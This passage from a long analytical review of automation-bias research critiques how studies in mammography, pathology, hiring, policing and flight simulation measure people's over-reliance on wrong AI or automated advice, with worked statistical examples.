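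Even then, the choices alone wouldn't show how participants had reached them. Pal and colleagues could not tell how much attention people had paid to each recommendation, and they propose tracking eye movements in future studies. The evidence from AutoCAMS suggests that eye tracking would be useful but incomplete, because several students there opened the contradicting readings and still didn't take them in. It would also be easy to ask participants afterwards what each source had recommended.

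## When the contradicting evidence is the person's own reading of the case

When a doctor uses an aid to read a scan, the evidence that the aid is wrong is usually the scan itself, rather than a gauge or a second adviser. A doctor who cannot read the scan will not see that it contradicts the aid. An experienced radiologist may recognise a faint shadow as a tumour where a trainee sees ordinary tissue. If the aid reports that the scan is normal, only the radiologist has a strong reason to disagree, though both are looking at the same image.

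In most experiments with professionals, the contradicting evidence is the person's own reading of the case. Researchers take cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them and see who follows it. This is closer to real work than a simulator with infallible gauges, but researchers can't be sure how strong the contradiction was, because a trainee who accepts a wrong suggestion may have abandoned a correct reading or may never have had one.

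To tell these apart, researchers need either an unaided answer from each participant or a comparable group without the aid. In these experiments, a person's unaided answer also indicates how strong their own evidence was.

### Counting correct answers that turn wrong

Suppose a radiologist decides whether each of 200 scans shows a tumour, and later reads them again with an aid that is wrong on 40 of them. Working alone, the radiologist judged 30 of those 40 correctly. With the aid, the radiologist gets nine of those 30 wrong. The share of initially correct answers that became wrong after wrong advice is 9/30, or 30%. Medical researchers call each of these nine changes a negative consultation, and a change from wrong to right after correct advice a positive consultation.

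Some researchers divide by all the aided answers instead, which gives 9/200, or 4.5%. A hospital can use that rate to see how often the problem occurs, but the rate depends heavily on how often the aid errs. Equally credulous radiologists would have a lower rate with an aid that erred less often.

Other studies count every answer that matches wrong advice as automation bias, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did in a simulation of breast imaging with medical residents. The radiologist in the example had already misread the other ten scans. If those answers stay the same, 19 of the 40 match the aid, and this measure would put automation bias at 47.5%, although the aid changed only nine answers.

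Even the 30% may be too high, because people don't always give the same answer twice. If the radiologist would have misread three of the 30 scans on a second unaided reading, the aid accounts for a net six of the nine changes. Researchers can correct for this only if some participants read the cases twice without the aid.

A change in overall accuracy is even less informative, because it combines answers that went from right to wrong with answers that went from wrong to right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, compared people's answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). A fall of 4.8 points could mean that 4.8% of answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or that 14.8% went from right to wrong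 and 10% from wrong to right.

None of these measures shows why someone changed an answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents for their reasons. Their reasons for changing how they classified a mammogram were fairly evenly divided between having overlooked something the AI drew attention to and trusting the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. People's explanations can be unreliable, though, as they were for the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that didn't exist.

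### Mammograms with missing or wrong advice

Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, asked 20 readers to decide from 60 sets of mammograms which women to recall for further tests. Half of the sets showed cancer. A computer program marked suspicious areas for the readers, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers on which its output had been wrong. A separate group of 19 readers judged the same cases without the program.

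The readers with the program detected fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for the cancers it had failed to mark correctly. The difficulty of the images can't explain this, because both groups saw the same ones. But the groups had different readers, so some of the gap could reflect a difference in skill.

These were omission errors, so the program's output didn't explicitly contradict anyone's reading, but a reader can easily take a missing mark as a sign that the mammogram is normal.

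In 2008, Alberdi and colleagues examined the same problem in more detail in *CAD in mammography*, using 5,839 reports that readers had written on 59 cancer cases in an earlier trial. Readers were less likely to detect a cancer if the program hadn't marked it, and more likely to classify a harmless feature as cancer if the program had marked it. In about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a patient, the reader was responding to something other than the cancer. Most experiments would count those decisions as correct, even though the reader had misread the case.

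Later experiments gave radiologists an explicit wrong answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

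| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large gaps don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the table compares ratings under right and wrong advice but includes no unaided ratings. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the 12 mammograms correctly without advice, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 percentage points. If they would have rated only 25% correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered it by about five points, and most of the gap came from correct suggestions helping them with the other mammograms.

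The radiologists also didn't always copy the system. Inexperienced readers misrated about a fifth of the mammograms for which it had suggested the right rating. If the rates in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, these readers got about 62% of them right, while copying every suggestion would have gotten 70% right. They therefore seem to have both rejected too many correct suggestions and accepted too many wrong ones.

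Experience helped most when the system was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. This could be because they trusted the system more, but it could equally be because their own reading gave them less reason to reject the suggestion. Only an unaided rating would tell these explanations apart.

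*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides that comparison in a smaller study. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where a vessel branches off. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

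This is good evidence that the false alarms influenced the inexperienced readers, because the scans and readers were the same in both conditions. But the same few people produced all 30 readings in each group, so one unusually suggestible reader could account for much of the difference. And a reader who moves from the lowest rating to the next one up has become only slightly more suspicious, and might not have treated the patient differently.

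AI that misses a cancer may also make radiologists look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, in which people follow an aid without properly consulting the evidence. If that is what happened, the radiologists' skill at interpreting a tumour helped them less than it should have because they spent less time looking for one.

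### Separating skill from the threshold for saying yes

A wrong suggestion can make readers worse at distinguishing healthy patients from ill ones, or it can make them more willing to call any patient ill. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, measures these effects separately using two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of ill patients the reader calls ill, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of healthy patients the reader calls ill.

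Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these standard formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, is higher for people who are better at telling the cases apart. The second, c, is their threshold, which is zero when they are as likely to miss an illness as to raise a false alarm, positive when they need more evidence to say yes, and negative when they need less.

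Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without. The table shows how two aids might affect the results.

| Reading | Tumours identified | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an aid | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| With an aid that only lowers the threshold | 90 | 34 | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| With an aid that improves discrimination | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |

The radiologist finds ten more tumours with either aid. But with one of them, the radiologist is no better at recognising tumours and just says yes more often. A study that counted only detected tumours would not show this difference.

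Benk and Miller tested whether AI recommendations shift the threshold. They analysed data from 290 people in the UK, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some sets contained words that seemed to fit a theme but belonged to other groups. A control group worked without AI. Three groups saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence with AI but received no recommendation. Everyone did ten trials with feedback and ten without.

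Compared with the control group, recommendations lowered the threshold *c* by 0.19 on their own, by 0.34 with an explanation and by 0.21 with the AI tool. The tool without recommendations lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller therefore describe the lower threshold as a hidden bias that does not show up in ordinary measures of performance.

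But a lower threshold isn't always worse. People in this task were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a baseline *c* of 1.16. If their d′ had been 1.5, they would have identified only about 34% of the themes, with a false alarm rate of 3%. Lowering *c* by 0.34 would have raised those figures to about 47% and 6%. If half of the sets contained the theme, accuracy would have risen from about 66% to 71%. Whether a shift in the threshold is a mistake depends on how common the condition is and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

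The difference between AI with and without recommendations is also less clear than it appears from the significance tests. A recommendation alone lowered the threshold by only 0.1 more than the tool without one, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.06. The effect of the explanation was more convincing.

These measures can also miss over-reliance for a more general reason. An aid that recommends "yes" on some cases and "no" on others may lower a person's threshold for saying "yes" on the former and raise it on the latter. If the two shifts are equal, the average threshold stays the same even though the person follows the aid closely. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the measures separately for each recommendation if they have enough cases, but Benk and Miller's 20 trials per person leave few for each.

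Benk and Miller also report that expertise gave no protection, because people who knew more about the task did better at it but did not have a different threshold. Their participants were laypeople doing word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about specialists, and in the aneurysm study the very experienced readers held steady.

### Pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied automation bias alongside anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Twenty-eight pathology experts each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again, at least two weeks later, with an AI model's prediction. Doctors use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. If they overestimate, the test may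 miss a mutation.

The researchers used a real model's predictions instead of inventing wrong ones. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common method of reading DNA needs at least that share of tumour cells. They counted automation bias when an expert who had been correct alone saw a prediction on the wrong side of 25% and then gave an estimate on that side too. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed a correct prediction to the correct side.

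The model therefore turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, at least among changes that agreed with its prediction. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results are possible because many estimates can move closer to the truth without crossing 25%, while a few cross it in the wrong direction.

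Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% rate is in line with the 6% to 11% found in an earlier review of medical studies. But they divide by all the aided estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert had already been wrong. As a hypothetical example, if the model had been on the wrong side of the line for a quarter of the images, and experts had initially been right in 100 of those 140 estimates, 38% of the correct answers would have turned wrong. A low overall rate can therefore coexist with frequent deference in cases where the model is wrong and the expert was initially right.

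The researchers measured anchoring by how far experts moved towards the prediction, whether or not this changed their choice. The weight of the advice is the distance an expert moved towards it, divided by the distance between the expert's first estimate and the advice. Green and Chen calculated the influence of a risk score in the same way, but from group averages.

An expert who starts at 10%, sees a prediction of 20% and settles on 15% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Every figure is below 25%, so this can't count as automation bias. If another expert starts at a correct 24%, sees 34% and settles on 26%, the weight is only 0.2, but the answer has changed from right to wrong.

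The researchers estimated the weights with a regression that predicted each aided estimate from the expert's unaided estimate and the model's prediction. The unaided estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the prediction 0.44. They interpret this as moderate anchoring.

A weight of 0.44 is probably not a bias. Averaging two independent estimates is sensible if they are about equally accurate, and Rosbach and colleagues themselves cite research that treats a weight of about 50% as rational. The model's prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so giving the two nearly equal weight looks reasonable.

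It is also unclear how much of the 0.44 came from seeing the prediction, because nobody judged the images a second time without AI. A second look alone would have produced a similar pattern. In the extreme case where the model is always exactly right and experts make fresh random errors each time, their second estimates would centre on the true value, which is also the model's prediction. The regression would then give the prediction a weight of 1 and the first estimate a weight of 0, even if the experts had never seen the prediction.

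The same problem affects another result. The prediction's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts may have recognised the better predictions. But these were selected for beating the first estimate, so they include many cases where that estimate was badly wrong and a second look would have improved it anyway. The 0.30 for poor predictions is stronger evidence of influence, because a second look should not systematically move people towards a worse answer, though it might if the features that misled the model also misled the experts.

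### What time pressure changed

Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the prediction's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring. The countdown might also have made relying on the model more sensible, since the mean error of the experts' unaided estimates rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points under time pressure.

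Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases under the countdown and 19 without it. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, which the researchers describe as an increase in severity. But with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference is only about 1.35 standard errors if we treat the cases as independent, so it could easily be chance.

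More experienced pathologists relied less on the model, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who were more confident while using the model relied on it more. Their confidence may have led them to accept its predictions, but agreeing with the model may also have made them more confident.

For these comparisons, the researchers used a version of the weight that ignores direction. It divides the distance between the expert's two estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the second estimate to the prediction. An expert who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and then answers 10% gets a reliance score of 0.25, despite moving away from the prediction. People whose estimates vary more from one occasion to the next can therefore appear more reliant. If experienced pathologists are more consistent, this would account for part of their lower scores.

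### Physicians with wrong advice from ChatGPT

An image-reading aid usually gives a category or a number, while a language model can also give reasons that sound persuasive. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a registered randomized trial of how physicians use such advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received error-free suggestions, and the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score.

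The physicians whose suggestions contained errors scored significantly lower. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest were unlikely to be misled by it, so the average difference between the groups understates the effect on people who used the advice. For example, if the errors affected only those who consulted ChatGPT, a ten-point drop in the group's average would mean an average drop of about 14 points among them.

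Random assignment makes it likely that the errors caused the difference. But the trial compares bad advice with good advice, so like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group, and only the rest from bad advice leading the other group to abandon correct judgments. A third group working without ChatGPT would have allowed the two effects to be measured separately.

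The trial also can't show whether the AI course helped, because everyone had taken it. It does show that wrong advice still influenced physicians after 20 hours of training, even when they could have ignored the AI. It doesn't show that fluent language was responsible, because both groups read fluent suggestions and nobody received the same errors in a plainer form.

### Job applications with planted errors

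Outside medicine, the evidence in a case can be easier to interpret. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people to imagine that they worked in personnel selection and to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated how suitable the applicants were. For each job, the researchers planted three errors in the ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

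Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles and comparing them with the job description. That takes some effort but little expertise, because a missing qualification, unlike a faint shadow on a mammogram, is fairly clear to anyone who looks for it. The task therefore suited the participants, since 90% were students and only ten reported experience in human resources.

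Kupfer and colleagues measured automation bias by how little people checked, using the time they spent, their clicks and the pages they opened. People who opened more of the detailed pages chose more of the suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. We would expect this if checking exposes errors, but conscientious people may both check more and choose more carefully, so the correlations don't prove that more checking would have helped people who checked less.

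The experiment tested this more directly by warning some participants that such systems make errors. For the first job, the warned participants opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. But they didn't make significantly better choices. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group averaged 4.10 for one job and 4.46 for the other. These high averages left little room for improvement.

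Even so, the warned participants rated their own decisions more highly. The researchers write that the warning tended to increase checking on every measure, but their figures don't quite support this. For the first job, the warned group spent about 121 seconds on the main profile pages, and the control group spent 234.

Other participants read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They checked no more than the control group did. Mosier and colleagues had similar difficulty making pilots accountable through an instruction.

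Checking scores don't measure whether people follow wrong advice. Someone might open every profile and still choose an overrated applicant, just as some students in AutoCAMS accepted faulty diagnoses despite checking them. Kupfer and colleagues had planted the errors needed to detect this, and could have counted how often people chose each overrated applicant with and without the dashboard's ratings. Their count of suitable applicants combines those errors with every other mistake.

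### Police officers who already have an opinion

Professionals may give more weight to their own judgment than students do. *"Just like I thought"* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Its recommendations agreed or disagreed with the officers' intuitive professional judgment, and came with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. Explanations did not increase their trust.

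The disagreements are the conflict trials, and there the officers tended to keep their own view, as participants in the experiments on reoffending did.

This is reassuring if the officer is right and the system is wrong. But an officer who rejects advice because it is unwelcome will also reject correct advice. Selten and colleagues point out that this limits how far fair AI systems can correct human prejudice. The pattern resembles selective adherence to advice that fits a stereotype, except that the existing belief here is the officer's judgment of the case, which may be well founded.

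Officers who follow only confirming advice could still make worse decisions because of it. An officer who is 60% sure of a hunch might normally look for more information before acting, but stop when the system agrees. The final choice would be the same as the initial judgment, so a measure based on changed answers would show no influence. Researchers would have to measure how much the officers investigated before deciding, as the AutoCAMS experiments did with mouse clicks.

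## Why flight simulations found the bias and the Dutch surveys did not

In Skitka's first flight simulation, students followed about 65% of the false directives, although they knew that the contradicting instruments were always right. In the Dutch surveys, only 5% to 12% of each group followed a score that the written evaluations contradicted, and people didn't favour the algorithm over the human experts. The two designs differ in almost every way that might affect the result.

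| | First flight simulation | Dutch teacher surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Instruments that were always right | How often people followed the same score from human experts |
| Finding the contradiction | Look away from the joystick task to a gauge or the map | Read one table containing both sources |
| Competing tasks | Tracking, gauges and waypoints | None |
| Experience with the aid | Two practice runs, then eight flights | None, only a claim of 95% accuracy |
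| Number of decisions | 100 events, six with a false directive | One |
| Stakes | An imaginary flight | An imaginary teacher's job |
| Followed the contradicted advice | 65% | 5% to 12% |

The findings differ partly because the studies used different benchmarks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for a difference between two advisers, a comparison that Skitka's simulator study did not include, so the two findings are compatible.

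The benchmark doesn't explain why so many more people followed the contradicted advice in the simulator. To explain the difference, we need evidence from experiments that vary the other features in the table.

### The work of checking and the work of correcting

The most natural explanation of the gap is probably that students in the simulator had to take attention away from a moving target to find out that a directive was false, while survey participants had the contradiction in front of them. Several earlier results fit this explanation. When Skitka's written scenarios displayed both sources equally clearly, students showed no general preference for the computer. In the AutoCAMS experiments, many of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the necessary readings.

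But none of these comparisons changes only the effort checking takes. The scenarios also removed other pressures, and the AutoCAMS students chose how much to check, so those who skipped readings may have differed from the others in other ways.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did vary effort at random, in an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a particular year, and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's but had chosen them themselves so that they could control the errors. Half of the participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

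The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and correct. They were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics.

The extra work therefore seems to have raised people's threshold for calling a figure wrong, without clearly making them worse at the task. Laziness could explain this, because accepting a figure took one click. But having to find the right figure may also have made people recheck the table, where some discovered that the AI had been right. If so, the requirement discouraged some justified corrections but also prevented some mistaken ones.

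This is good evidence that a small amount of work changes how often people reject an AI's suggestion. It is weaker evidence about the flight simulator, because Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to act on a contradiction, whereas the simulator and the surveys differed in how much work it took to find one. In the simulator, resisting a false directive took no action, while obeying it meant pressing a button. In the teacher surveys, siding with the score took as much work as siding with the evaluations.

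Their results for different kinds of error are more relevant to finding it. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table, and only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. On one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

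This task falls somewhere between the simulator and the surveys. The evidence was on the same screen as the suggestion and participants weren't also flying an aircraft, but they still had to search the table for the relevant cell. They missed about a fifth of the simple errors. We can't say how many of these misses the AI caused, because the experiment had no group working without suggestions, and people misread tables unaided too. But displaying the evidence clearly did not ensure that people noticed the conflict. They spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 on screens with a correct one.

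The competing tasks in the simulator probably mattered too, but the evidence is also indirect. In the 1993 experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, people didn't over-rely on automation when monitoring it was their only task. But Rosbach's pathologists abandoned correct estimates for wrong predictions equally often with and without a countdown, and some of Skitka's crews resisted more false directives after training, with the same workload as before. Competing tasks make the bias easier to produce, but workload alone can't account for a rate of 65%.

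### Experience with the aid

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the difference mainly to trust. Pilots and doctors routinely use reliable automation and learn to depend on it, whereas most of the Dutch participants had little idea of how well algorithms perform. In the first two surveys, only 21% of those who received the algorithm's advice said they were familiar with the use of algorithms by public organisations.

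This explanation fits the professional pilots who shut down an engine, but it doesn't fit Skitka's students very well. The students had only ten minutes' practice and later rated their aid as 82% accurate, yet they followed it far more often than the Dutch participants followed an aid with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Perhaps the Dutch participants didn't believe the claim, or perhaps experience makes people check less without making them think more highly of the aid. Otherwise, we would expect the students to have followed their aid less often than the Dutch participants did.

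The Dutch data offer little support for an effect of familiarity either. In the first two surveys, people who knew about public algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as people who didn't. Among the 498 civil servants unfamiliar with such algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, not a statistically significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as a sign that the childcare benefits scandal, rather than a deeper distrust, made civil servants avoid the algorithm. But if about half of the 498 saw each kind of advice, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 points against the algorithm to 3 points in its favour. That range includes the 3.8-point gap among all the civil servants, so the unfamiliar ones may not have differed from their colleagues.

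Experiments that vary what people see the aid do provide better evidence. In the second AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an early wrong diagnosis made students less likely to follow a later one. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference, so seeing one failure seems to matter more than seeing extra successes.

Lyell and Coiera's review reported that people made more errors with aids whose accuracy was constant than with aids whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, concludes from this that more accurate algorithms make automation bias more likely. That doesn't quite follow, because the review's contrast is between constant and varying accuracy. In the 1993 experiment, people relied too much even on the less accurate of the two constant systems. Still, the aid in Skitka's simulator had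 a steady error rate, so the review would lead us to expect more errors from the students who used it.

Beck and colleagues tried to create an early impression of the AI by making its first three figures either all correct or all wrong. Neither version changed how people treated the remaining seven. This may mean that people judged each figure afresh, as the researchers suggest. But anyone who accepted the three wrong figures as correct would have had no reason to become suspicious of the AI.

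The Dutch surveys gave each participant one unfamiliar case, so they couldn't create the habits that develop over a long session. Students in the simulator received a false directive on only six of 100 events, while everyone in the surveys faced a conflict in their only decision. People may check less when conflicts are rare, but that is a conjecture about these two designs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves recommend experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly.

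### General trust in AI

Knowing about AI in general is different from having used a particular aid. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the effect of general knowledge in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some identifying features hidden.

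In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the source either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and they randomised whether the recommendation was right. In the control rounds, participants saw no recommendation and their first answer was final.

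Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. They predicted that people with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would judge it more appropriately. In their statistical model, people with the least background had a 20% probability of changing their answer after the AI's advice. This rose to 25% for people in the middle and fell to 16% for people with the most background.

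The curve fits the prediction, but it doesn't show who relied on the AI too much, because the researchers counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. People in the middle may have been more open to advice, both good and bad. The drop at the upper end also depends on few participants, since about three-quarters scored in the bottom third of the index's range.

It would be hard to define over-reliance in this task anyway. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%), barely better than chance. A person who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested source. The advice was probably right about half the time, since the researchers used equal numbers of correct and incorrect versions, but participants could not have known that.

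A result in the appendix is more informative about good judgment. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it, but that knowledge was not randomly assigned, and these people may also have differed in education or in how carefully they did the task.

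The experiment also compared an AI with a human adviser. People changed their answers more often for the human analyst when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when they described the adviser as still in testing. This fits Aghazadeh and colleagues' argument that a high stated accuracy impresses people more in a human than in a machine. The evidence is relevant because the researchers assigned both the source and the description at random, but indirect because the descriptions contained no percentages.

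One regression shows a larger advantage for the AI, of 4.5 percentage points, but this may be because it apparently includes about 10,000 control rounds in which nobody could change an answer. If people had followed the AI and the analyst equally often, changing 23% of their answers in each case, counting the control rounds as unchanged answers would alone produce a gap of about 4.6 points. The overall preference for the AI may therefore be close to zero, as it was in the first two Dutch surveys.

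Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward studied trust in algorithms for policy uses ranging from election forecasts to predictions of reoffending. Their 2019 paper, *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, is an early version of the 2022 article that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss. The high trust they eventually reported rules out one simple explanation of the Dutch result, that people answering a survey are always sceptical of algorithms.

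General attitudes towards AI seem to affect how people treat its mistakes. Beck and colleagues asked some of their participants about AI a week before the task, so the task is unlikely to have shaped their answers, as it may have in the investment study by Pal and colleagues. People with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. But the task favoured sceptics, because someone who rejected every figure on the seven scored tables would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every figure. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the sceptics' tendency to reject correct figures would have reduced their accuracy much more.

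### Accountability, pay and expertise

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the other students. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but says it is unclear whether such findings apply to people working with today's technology.

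*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. The estimates are rough because the students were divided among four conditions, and it is unclear how many errors came from following the aid against better evidence.

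The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues couldn't improve pilots' performance by making them accountable, and Kupfer's participants didn't check job applicants more thoroughly when told they would have to explain their choices. The pilots may already have felt responsible, because they are responsible whenever they fly. Or accountability may work only when people believe that someone will examine how they used the aid.

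There is some direct experimental evidence that accountability reduces the bias, but it doesn't readily explain why the simulator and survey results differ. Neither experiment made people justify their decisions afterwards, so the explanation would only work if the Dutch participants felt more accountable for an imaginary teacher than the students did for an imaginary flight. They may have, because taking away a named person's job feels more personal than pressing the wrong button, but this is conjecture.

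Money is a weaker explanation. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. But a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 payment, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger incentives. The researchers suggest that participants were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the tables limited their performance.

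Expertise doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of results either. Students and professional pilots both followed false messages in simulators, while members of the public and civil servants both mostly rejected the score in surveys. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but Jovchevski and colleagues point to evidence that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One possible explanation is that professionals get better at reading the evidence over a career, but may also spend years with an aid that hardly ever fails.

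### How displaying the conflict may change behaviour

The design of the test may also have kept the Dutch figures low. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc put each teacher's score and evaluation side by side in a small table. A participant who sees a 4 next to a very positive evaluation will almost certainly wonder why they disagree. An official with a large pile of files might read the score first and only glance at the rest.

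Displaying the conflict allowed the researchers to test how people weigh one source against the other. If the evaluations had been hard to find, a participant who followed the score might never have seen them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also argue that comparing a number with written evidence is typical of public decisions that involve algorithms. They modelled their scale on COMPAS, a risk score that also runs from 1 to 10 and that American judges receive with a case file.

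The surveys therefore test the strong form of automation bias much better than the weak form, in which people never look at the contradicting evidence. Studies 1 and 2 also excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes. This is sensible because careless answers hide real effects, but careless readers are also the most likely to decide by the number alone. The exclusions probably made little difference to the main result, because the civil servants had no attention check and followed the algorithm even less often.

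### When the evidence is too strong or too weak

An experiment can reveal a preference for machines only if the other evidence does not already settle people's choices. Suppose the odds that people follow a piece of advice are 1.5 times as high when it comes from an algorithm as when it comes from a human expert. The percentage-point difference between the two then depends heavily on how often people follow the expert.

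| Follow the human expert | Follow the algorithm | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 10.5% | 15.0% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 39.1% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 |

To calculate how many participants study 1 needed, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc assumed that 30% would follow the human experts, but only about 12% did. The written evaluations evidently influenced participants more than expected, so a bias of a given strength would have produced roughly half as large a difference.

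Even the low figures may overstate how many people deliberately followed the score. In the algorithm group of study 1, 11.5% chose the teacher with the lowest score, but 11.2% chose the teacher whom neither source ranked last. Some of the 11.2% may have misread the table or answered carelessly. If careless answers were spread evenly across the three teachers, a similar number of people would have chosen the lowest-scored teacher by accident. Others may have wanted a compromise, because in the sharper conflict the remaining teacher had a middling score and a middling evaluation. If most of the 11.5% were accidents, hardly anyone deliberately followed the score, so its source could have had little influence on how many did.

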